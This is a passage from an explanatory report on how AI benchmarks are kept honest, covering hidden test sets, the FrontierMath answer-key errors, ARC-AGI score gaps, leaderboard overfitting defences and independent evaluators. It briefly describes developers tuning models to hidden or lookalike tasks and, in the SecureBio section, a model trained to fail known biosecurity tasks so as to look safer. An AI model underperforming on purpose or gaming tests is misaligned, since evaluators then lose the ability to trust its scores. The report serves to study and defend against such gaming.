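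Rivals have at least shown that a model can score highly without access to the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system of that name solved 23 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, compared with 18 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers could not see the problems or the system's work during the test. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Google's system had no token limit, whereas Epoch AI usually allows one million tokens per problem.

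The later evidence makes large-scale memorisation by OpenAI's newer models unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller advantage, and none of it comes from testing o3 directly.

### Was the test sound?

Even an honest score can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced o3's result, Glazer expected the model to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes the disappointment a few months later, when its author, a former Olympiad silver medallist, found that o3-mini could not solve recent Olympiad problems and did worse on Hungarian school competitions than the author had at about 15. The author suspected the answer format was largely responsible. Problems with numerical answers often reward recognising a familiar pattern and calculating correctly, while the Olympiad requires proofs. Longer reasoning time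 may also have helped OpenAI's score.

Some of the mathematicians noticed similar limits in later models. Jay Pantone found that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved two of his problems correctly, but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about and that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI allows web searches, and finding an obscure paper is a useful research skill, but it isn't quite the skill the author meant to test.

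Many of the problems were also wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After people reviewed the problems thoroughly, the share with errors rose to 42% (128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4). On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

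An earlier correction shows how such an error distorts a score. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the statement of one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer did not match the official one, which was for the problem as intended. Epoch AI also found faults in two Tier 4 problems that month, one in the grader and one in the problem statement. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both, which raised its score by about 4 percentage points.

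Errors like these may have made AI progress look slower than it was. Before the review, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported on 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. Some of the problems it never solved probably had wrong answers in the key, though at the time the small gain looked like a limit on the model's ability.

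Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that scores on the corrected version are "higher across the board" and that the rankings are similar. The errors had therefore distorted the scores much more than the rankings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first in June, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The correction also provides some indirect evidence about memorisation. Under the old answer key, a model that had memorised the key would have got credit for repeating its wrong answers, while a model that solved those problems correctly would have been marked wrong. If OpenAI's models had memorised the key, correcting it should have made them fall behind their rivals. The similar rankings suggest that there was no large effect of this kind, although a small one might not change the order. Epoch AI could test for memorisation more directly by checking whether OpenAI's models had given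 the old wrong answers more often than other models did.

The errors also make the December 2024 score harder to interpret. If the 180 problems OpenAI used had the same share of errors as Tiers 1–3 as a whole, and o3 failed every faulty problem, then its score of 25.2% would mean it solved about 44% of the sound ones. The true figure is probably lower, since a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem was meant to ask. Even so, faulty problems may have lowered o3's score by more than OpenAI's access could have raised it.

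Secrecy protected the problems from contamination but made the errors harder to find. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to show the problems to outside mathematicians, and rival developers could not inspect the answers their models failed to match. Publishing the problems would not have guaranteed that anyone checked them, though. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* identifies a faulty definition in the first public example. It took five minutes to spot, but apparently nobody had reported it in the four months since Epoch AI published the problem.

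## How does holding out test data work, and when does it fail?

Holding out test items prevents training on the test from inflating a model's score, and the gap between the model's scores on public and hidden items gives an estimate of overfitting. Both benefits depend on who can see which parts of the hidden items. FrontierMath's planned holdout set of 50 problems, for example, withheld the solutions from OpenAI but not the questions.

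### Who sees the questions

The table compares six designs. The last column assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers, except in the first row.

| Design | What a developer can see before the test | What its servers receive during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private set, run on the evaluator's machines | A description | Nothing |
| Public and private split | The public items, with answers | The private questions |
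| Semi-private set | Public practice tasks, with answers | The hidden questions, under an agreement to delete them |
| Questions shared without solutions | The questions | The same questions |
| Regularly refreshed items | Retired items, with answers | New questions |
| Unsolved problems with machine-checked answers | All the questions (nobody has the answers) | The same questions |

Only the fully private design keeps the questions entirely from the developer, because the developer submits its software to whoever holds the questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software this way. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST often keeps the images secret even after the test, as Truong, Wang and colleagues describe in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs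 the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, does something similar in its competition. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the competition site Kaggle runs the entries on the private tasks without internet access.

Developers of the leading closed models don't share their weights, so evaluators have to send test questions to the developers' servers. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes AI harder to test than people. Someone who sits the SAT, an American college admission test, will remember a few questions at most, but a developer can store every question. The developer doesn't receive the official answers, but it could work them out.

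Evaluators mostly rely on contracts to prevent this. ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain any data. In June 2026 that requirement conflicted with a new Anthropic policy of keeping all Claude Fable 5 prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model rather than expose its hidden tasks. Anthropic therefore had no independent score for the model on a prominent benchmark, although ARC Prize verified scores for a later model, Claude Opus 5, in July.

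Secure computing could reduce the need to rely on promises. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read, and can produce a signed record of which program ran. An evaluator could send encrypted questions to a model inside such an area without revealing them to the developer or gaining access to the model's weights. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, suggest a related arrangement in which developers package their models in sealed containers and a neutral host runs them.

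Either system would need the developer's cooperation, and someone both sides trust would have to check the software. A developer that couldn't read the prompts couldn't screen them for misuse, unless it put an automatic filter inside the protected area. A signed record could also show whether the tested model was the one the developer later released.

### How large must a gap be?

Suppose a benchmark has 250 visible items and 50 hidden ones of equal difficulty, and a model's true accuracy is 50%. The two scores will differ by chance even if the model has never seen any of the items. The standard error of the gap is

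√(0.5 × 0.5 / 250 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = √0.006 ≈ 0.0775

or about 7.75 percentage points. A gap is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 15 points. A model could score 60% on the visible items and 48% on the hidden ones without giving good evidence of overfitting.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the small hidden set. Even with an unlimited number of visible items, the standard error would still be 7.1 points. If overfitting added 15 points to the visible score, the gap would be significant only about half the time. The inflation would have to be about 22 points for an 80% chance of detection. For a 5-point gap to be significant, each set would need about 770 items. The 1,205 problems in GSM1k were enough to detect drops of 8%, but 50 would have been too few.

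These calculations also require the two sets to be equally hard. One way to achieve this is to split a single pool of items so that both sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai law, holds out 500 items spread evenly over 17 areas of law and publishes a practice set with the same structure. A gap between scores on those two sets is unlikely to come from a difference in subject matter.

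### The ARC Prize's test of o3

In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of how coloured grids are transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 the ARC Prize foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 400 public tasks and 100 semi-private ones, at two levels of computing power, and published the scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The table also includes three earlier systems that the foundation had used to compare the two sets. The last column assumes that those systems were tested on the same numbers of tasks.

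| System | Public score | Semi-private score | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, less computing | 82.8% | 75.7% | 1.5 |
| o3 preview, more computing | 91.5% | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| icecuber (winner in 2020) | 39% | 17% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 1.7 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% | −0.2 |

Only icecuber's gap is too large to be explained by chance. That program searched through combinations of handwritten operations, and its author had probably chosen operations that suited the public tasks. Neither of o3's gaps is statistically significant, and ARC Prize now says that the public tasks in this version were easier, which would produce a gap even without overfitting.

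The comparison could not show how much o3 had gained from preparation. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of a separate public training set, which teaches the format and the basic concepts. This training could have raised both scores without creating a gap between them, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of the model without it.

A hidden test set also can't guarantee that users get the model that earned the score. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the version of o3 OpenAI released scored 53% on the semi-private set at a medium reasoning setting, while the preview version scored 76% and 88%.

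ARC Prize has since formalised its procedures. Under a programme it announced in November 2025, it treats only scores on its hidden sets as verified. It acknowledges in its current policy that the semi-private tasks may leak over time because it sends them to outside companies, so it aims to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also leaves web search off during tests, since a model's searches could put the tasks on the internet.

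The foundation monitors the gap between scores on the public and hidden tasks for signs of a leak as well as overfitting. If models used to score higher on the public tasks and the gap shrinks, the hidden tasks may have leaked and become as familiar as the public ones. An evaluator who assumes that contamination always widens the gap could mistake this for a sign of less contamination.

For systems that outsiders submit for verification, the foundation accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit looks too strict. With 120 semi-private tasks and a true accuracy of 50%, the semi-private score alone has a standard error of 4.6 points, so an honest developer's system would exceed the limit about half the time. Matching the two sets of tasks closely would reduce the problem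 somewhat.

It can also be hard to tell which set is easier. The foundation's April report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the public tasks as easier than the private ones. In its current policy, the foundation describes the public tasks as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score lower on them. A gap that would have looked suspicious under the April description could be normal under the current one.

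### Training on lookalikes

Developers can also raise their scores on a hidden test set by training on close imitations of the public tasks, if the public and hidden tasks are similar enough. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a process in which a developer asks a model to invent tasks like the public ones, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. Repeating this many times can produce millions of tasks, so that almost any hidden task resembles something in the training data.

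The foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gives models the grids as numbers and doesn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material. It isn't evidence that the held-out tasks leaked, because the public tasks use the same colours.

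ARC-AGI-3 is harder to imitate. Its tasks are small games with no instructions, and the solver has to work out the goal and how to reach it in few moves. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation also deliberately gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones.

In an early trial, researchers built harnesses for three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the whole public set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with one of these harnesses on a variant of one game, up from 0.0% without it. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Preparation for familiar games evidently didn't carry over to all the others.

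If the private games are meant to test different skills from the public ones, a gap between public and private scores no longer measures overfitting. Making the two sets similar allows a fair comparison, but it also lets developers prepare for the private games by imitating the public ones.

The different sets may not have removed the advantage of preparation either. The best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games when ARC-AGI-3 came out. By 24 July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder notes that, unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was still in development when the format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, another developer's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. The tie is consistent with targeted training for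 ARC-AGI-3, but the two benchmarks may also measure different abilities, and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

### Why repeated scores wear out a hidden set

Hidden test items gradually lose their value if developers can keep asking for scores. Every score gives developers some information about the hidden answers, and by repeatedly keeping the changes that raise the score, they slowly fit the model to those answers.

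Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse this problem for machine-learning competitions. Suppose a participant settles on k submissions in advance and the organiser scores them on n hidden items. The probability that at least one measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of error that grows slowly with the number of submissions, like √(log(k)/n). On 120 items, the margin is 12 points for one submission, 19 for a hundred and 24 for 15,154. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 ARC competition had 15,154 entries.

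The formula no longer holds once participants use earlier scores to choose later submissions. The error can then grow like √(k/n), which is much faster. Suppose there are 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and a participant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The luckiest set should score about 52.6%. But the participant can also discard every set that scored below 50% and take the majority answer among the rest for each question. Most of the remaining sets beat chance only slightly, but combining them adds up these small advantages. The combined guesses should score about 61% on the leaderboard and 50% on new questions.

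Developers of language models usually can't submit arbitrary answers like this, because the evaluator runs the model. But they could learn about a hidden set in the same way, though more slowly, by choosing between training methods based on their scores on it.

The ARC competition limits what teams can gain from repeated entries by using a second hidden test set. Semi-private tasks determine the running standings, and fully private tasks determine the winners. In 2025, ARC Prize also required participants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. The 1,455 teams made an average of about ten entries each, but none could use feedback from the fully private tasks to improve a later entry.

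#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. Their algorithm works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size, such as 2 percentage points.
2. Measure the error rate of each new submission on the hidden items.
3. If it is lower than the participant's published best by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
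4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If a participant's best error rate so far is 30%, a submission with an error rate of 29% is scored as 30%, and one with 27.3% is scored as 28%. The participant can't tell whether a small change helped or hurt, so the random-guess trick fails. With a suitable step size, the error in the published best grows no faster than about the cube root of log(kn)/n, however the participant chooses submissions. Blum and Hardt also give a version that automatically sets the step to about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one.

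They tried the automatic version of the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition about predicting the quality of photographs. The ranking hardly changed, but the competition had suffered little overfitting, so this shows only that the Ladder does little harm in an ordinary competition. It helped in a simulated attack with random guesses, where the standard leaderboard became badly wrong and the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

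Blum and Hardt also suggest why overfitting is often milder than the theory allows. Participants who only check whether a new submission is well ahead of their old one are in effect following the Ladder voluntarily. This may partly explain why Recht and colleagues found so little overfitting after years of research on ImageNet.

The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The number of items also grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error requires eight times as many. A developer that tests many anonymous variants of a model would have a similar advantage if the organiser treated each variant as a separate participant.

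#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method that compares a visible set with a hidden one. Applied to a benchmark, it works like this:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 1 percentage point, and a budget for how many times the hidden set may reveal overfitting.
2. Calculate each submission's score on both sets.
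3. If the scores differ by less than the threshold plus a small random amount, report the visible score.
4. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with some random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

A developer whose model does equally well on both sets learns only that the scores agree. The developer gets information about the hidden set only when the model has overfitted, and the noise makes that information imprecise. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the number of submissions that overfit grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden items.

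Both methods suit competitions with thousands of cheap labels better than benchmarks with a few dozen expensive tasks. With 120 hidden tasks and 15,154 submissions, the Ladder's cube-root formula gives an error of about 49 points before constant factors, which is too large to be a practical guarantee. Benchmark authors with few tasks have to limit the number of tests instead, and ARC Prize tells developers not to use its evaluations for repeated improvement.

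### How SecureBio protects its questions

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, combines several of these defences. It keeps some tasks for each evaluation entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on the rest. When it runs its other private tasks for a developer, it does not share the solutions or scoring information. It reports only summary scores, so that developers can't identify individual tasks and optimise for them. Its terms forbid developers to train on any part of an evaluation.

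It also puts canary strings in its evaluations and searches for tasks that have leaked. A canary string is a marker, usually a long random code, that should appear nowhere else. If the code turns up on a website, or a model can reproduce it, someone has probably copied the file. But if someone paraphrases a task or copies it without the code, searching for the code won't find the copy. A canary also can't show that a developer has kept the test prompts unless the evaluator included it in them.

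In biosecurity, it can be informative if a model scores either higher or lower on shared tasks than on unshared ones. If a developer wanted a low score and trained its model to refuse or fail the tasks it knew about, the model would look safer on those tasks than on the ones SecureBio had withheld.

Reporting only summary scores disadvantages both developers and benchmark authors. A developer that sees only its overall score can't point out that the answer key is wrong on a particular question. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports, but it has to find faulty tasks mostly without help from the companies whose models failed them.

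### Questions that expire

An author can also accept that questions will leak and replace them before the leaks matter much. LiveBench, for example, adds new questions every month. A developer that stores the questions during a test gains little, because the next model will face different ones. Wohnig and colleagues object that LiveBench still depends on one team's goodwill to keep writing questions. Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare a model tested in March with one tested in September, since the later questions may be easier.

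Wohnig and colleagues want to go further and turn AI benchmarks into supervised exams. In their proposed system, PeerBench, a network of independent testers would write new questions for each round, which would last about a month. Only models released before the testers wrote the questions could take part, so no developer could train a model for those questions.

Each tester would first publish a hash of the questions and scoring rules. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The tester would then question all the registered models and publish hashes of their answers. A public source of random numbers would select some of the questions for immediate release, and other testers would check them against the hashes and run them again. At the end of the round, the testers would publish everything and never use those questions again.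 Testers would also put down a deposit that they could lose for cheating.

The hashes keep a tester from quietly dropping questions after seeing which models failed, which secrecy alone doesn't prevent. They don't stop a tester from leaking questions to a friendly developer beforehand, and Wohnig and colleagues concede that training on the questions is infeasible only if the tester is honest. They expect other testers to notice suspicious scores, though a small leak would be harder to notice than a large one.

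Single-use questions are also expensive. At Heiner's estimate of $15,000 for a hard coding task, a round of 100 tasks would cost $1.5 million. Wohnig and colleagues suggest submission fees and public funding, and acknowledge that reusing some questions might be better. They also leave for future work the design of the reputation system that would determine how much each tester's results count. Their plan is more realistic as an occasional check alongside open benchmarks, which is how they present it, than as a replacement.

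### Problems that nobody has solved

Benchmark authors don't need to hide the answers if nobody knows them yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a public set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose those he considered important and difficult. To solve one, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

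This removes much of the need for secrecy. Developers can study the problems as much as they like, because a model that finds a proof has done what the benchmark is meant to measure. Outsiders can check the proof themselves, and Epoch AI has published the code for the whole test. Each model gets $300 of computing and up to 72 hours per problem, with no internet access. These set conditions make the results easier to interpret than a company's announcement that doesn't mention how many attempts failed.

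In the first results, from September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. With so few successes, the difference between 2 and 0 could easily be due to chance. Astra did solve the same two problems in every further attempt, ten in all including the official runs. It also solved three others at least once when Epoch AI allowed larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all these attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the official test.

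The design has its own weaknesses. Writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model might therefore make a real discovery and still score zero. The Lean version of a problem can also be wrong. AI wrote 18 of the 68 problem statements, and Epoch AI was still looking for experts to review them.

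Contamination will also return as people publish solutions. Epoch AI plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends. This works for published solutions, but a developer could solve a problem with a large internal effort, keep the proof private and train its next model on it. The model would then reproduce the proof within the $300 limit, and outsiders would have no publication date to show that the problem should be excluded.

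### The costs of secrecy

Most benchmarks can't use unsolved problems, so their authors have to decide how much to hide. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the content private, meaning the questions, the answers, the marking rule and the method of combining the marks. They recommend publishing the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They draw partly on economic models in which people have less reason to concentrate on a few measurable results when they don't know exactly how others will judge their work.

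The SAT is their main example. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They contrast it with Stanford University's HELM, which publishes almost all its prompts and results. This lets outsiders check the results, but it also lets developers train on the questions.

Keeping test material secret makes sense for questions and answers, but less so for scoring rules. Truong and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena's public rating formula gives developers something to optimise for. But researchers could measure the effect of private testing on Arena only because they knew how it calculated ratings. If a benchmark author hid the formula, outsiders would find it harder to discover manipulation or honest mistakes.

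Hiding questions makes mistakes harder to find, as FrontierMath's many faulty problems showed. It also doesn't correct a biased choice of questions. Wohnig and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that a particular group of models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage against newer ones. Hidden questions chosen this way would have the same bias, and outsiders would be less able to detect it.

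Outsiders can't repeat a private test. They can't check the marking, study which questions a model got wrong or confirm that a developer never had access to the questions. Publishing old questions after replacing them allows some of this checking, but only after people have relied on the scores. Independent reviewers could inspect the hidden questions sooner, but each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. ARC Prize has a panel of academics who review its general methods but not every result.

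Readers therefore have to trust whoever holds the questions. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high but trust in Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, as only moderate, although both keep their test data secret. NIST has no commercial interest in the results, while Scale AI also supplies training data to AI developers. If the same company writes both the training tasks and the test tasks, the two sets may follow similar patterns, which could give its customers' models an advantage even if no questions leak.

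## What can outsiders measure without the developer's help?

An evaluator who works independently of the developer uses only products that anyone can buy or download. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's competence, but they don't have to wonder what the evaluator promised in return for access.

### How evaluators test released models

The evaluator picks a version of the model and a company that serves it, fixes the settings, runs the tasks and publishes the scores, ideally with a log of what the model did. Epoch AI does this with Inspect, an open-source testing program from UK AISI. Epoch leaves each model's temperature at the default and runs most models several times on each benchmark. For most of the tests it runs itself, it publishes a log that shows each question, the model's response and how the scorer marked it. Readers must solve a CAPTCHA to open the log, which keeps out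 bots that might collect the questions for training data.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company combines nine tests into a single Intelligence Index. Every model gets the same prompts, and a failed request is retried up to 30 times so that a bad connection doesn't count as a wrong answer. The company's office-work test uses AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so that no single developer's model does all the marking. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the company's founders said they run the tests themselves because each developer prompts its models differently. They recalled that Google had used 32 worked examples per subject to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra past GPT-4 on MMLU.

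University researchers often build a benchmark and leave others to run it, although Stanford's HELM project runs tests itself. A group at Carnegie Mellon University created ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect and used it to test a Chinese model, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes. Z.ai had published the model's weights, so CAISI could run the model on its own servers without sending Z.ai any questions.

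Evaluators who want to publish early usually need the developer to give them access before launch. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch, and ARC Prize must have had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because it published results on launch day. An evaluator who waits for the public release publishes after the press has reported the developer's own figures.

### When independent scores differ from the developer's

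Scores measured by outsiders often differ little from published ones. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. None of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves, and these averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, which could easily be chance. But GPQA Diamond is a simple multiple-choice test, and the comparison covers only one model per developer.

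Evaluators and developers disagree more when the evaluator chooses different tests. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond (90% against 91%) and beat it on a set of competition mathematics problems (97% against 92%). But it trailed Opus on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 63%) and on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 60%).

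CAISI combined its results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

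The low scores on hidden tasks could mean DeepSeek had overfitted V4 Pro to public benchmarks. But the model also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges, so DeepSeek may have reported only results in its strongest subjects. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the least flattering ones afterwards. Still, CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to lead, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

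The choice of tests matters for American models too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced near-perfect scores on three benchmarks. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, the same as its predecessor and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra was better than its predecessor at long office tasks but worse at scientific programming and some other work.

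Sometimes the developer has tested a version that customers can't use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed several figures within hours. It raised the ExploitBench score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that was not on sale. OpenAI described the changes, some of which favoured Anthropic, as fixes and said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes but wanted companies that revise a score to state what they changed in the test.

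### The harness dispute over ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize gives every model the same simple harness for its puzzle games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time, and it deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the record instead of deleting parts of it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

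ARC Prize then tested Astra with the standard harness and with one that used OpenAI's settings. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. With those settings, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score at maximum effort with the standard harness.

Both results are useful, since the standard harness suits comparisons between models and OpenAI's settings are closer to what a customer can get. The mistake is to compare a score from one with a score from the other, as TNW admits it did with Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

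OpenAI made its criticism in public, where anyone could check it. Evaluators can get much of the benefit of a developer's advice when it is published like this, without a private relationship. CAISI, for example, used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### What a comparable test must record

Government institutes have begun to standardise this kind of testing. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises outside evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any AI judge. It also advises them to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the settings, the scoring rules and whether safeguards were on. The table shows how much some of these choices can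 affect results.

| What to record | Model and test | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | About 80% with some, below 40% with others | The Decoder |
| Programming interface | A MiniMax model on tau-bench | 23 points | Epoch AI |
| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 17.5% at low, 62.7% at maximum | ARC Prize |
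| Handling of refusals | Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond | 93% if another model answers, 56% if they count as failures | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

The differences between providers arise partly because some returned empty or cut-off answers, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong in this experiment. To catch such faults, the network advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. This is sensible, but it makes the score less independent, because an evaluator who looks for errors only when a score seems too low will correct errors only in the developer's favour.

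The network says that evaluators should mark every model's answers the same way, though prompts and settings can vary. Evaluators should adjust these on a separate set of questions, as METR does. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the score. This makes scores on a small test imprecise. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions, which would leave about 50 for the score, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score anywhere from 69% to 91%.

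The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards or settle what evaluators with little money should do first. It also leaves open how much to publish. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a companion post in which Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible, except about details that would help attackers or contaminate the test.

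### Costs, silent changes and terms of service

Artificial Analysis's founders spent only hundreds of dollars on their first tests. But ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra, at six reasoning levels in each of two harnesses, cost about $358,500, which few university groups could afford for one model.

A score also describes the product only as it was on the day of the test. The developer can later change the model, its filters or the way it runs without changing the name. Artificial Analysis measures speed every six hours, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. But it freezes a model's rating on the office-work test when it adds the model to the index, so the index would not reveal a later decline in that work.

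Terms of service can prevent a test, as when Anthropic's data-retention rule kept ARC Prize from testing Claude Fable 5. Read literally, a ban on trying to bypass safeguards would also prohibit much safety research.

### Testing from undisclosed accounts

A developer that recognises an evaluator's account could give it a better model or more computing power than other customers get. The risk is greatest when the developer supplies a private connection, because the evaluator can't see which model is behind it. Artificial Analysis has what it calls a mystery shopper policy. It registers accounts that don't use its internet domain, then runs capability and speed tests from them. Its founders told Latent Space that developers know about the policy but can't identify the accounts. None has objected, because each wants to be sure its rivals can't cheat either.

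The check can expose a large substitution but not a small one. In January 2026 the founders said the index's margin of error was at most one point in either direction. The difference between two scores therefore has a margin of up to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, and a smaller advantage could be mistaken for random variation.

Even if evaluators hide their account, a developer could recognise a famous benchmark from its wording, so the check works best with private questions. Evaluators would also need to repeat it, since a company could serve everyone a better model during launch week and a cheaper one afterwards.

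### Proposals to strengthen outside testing

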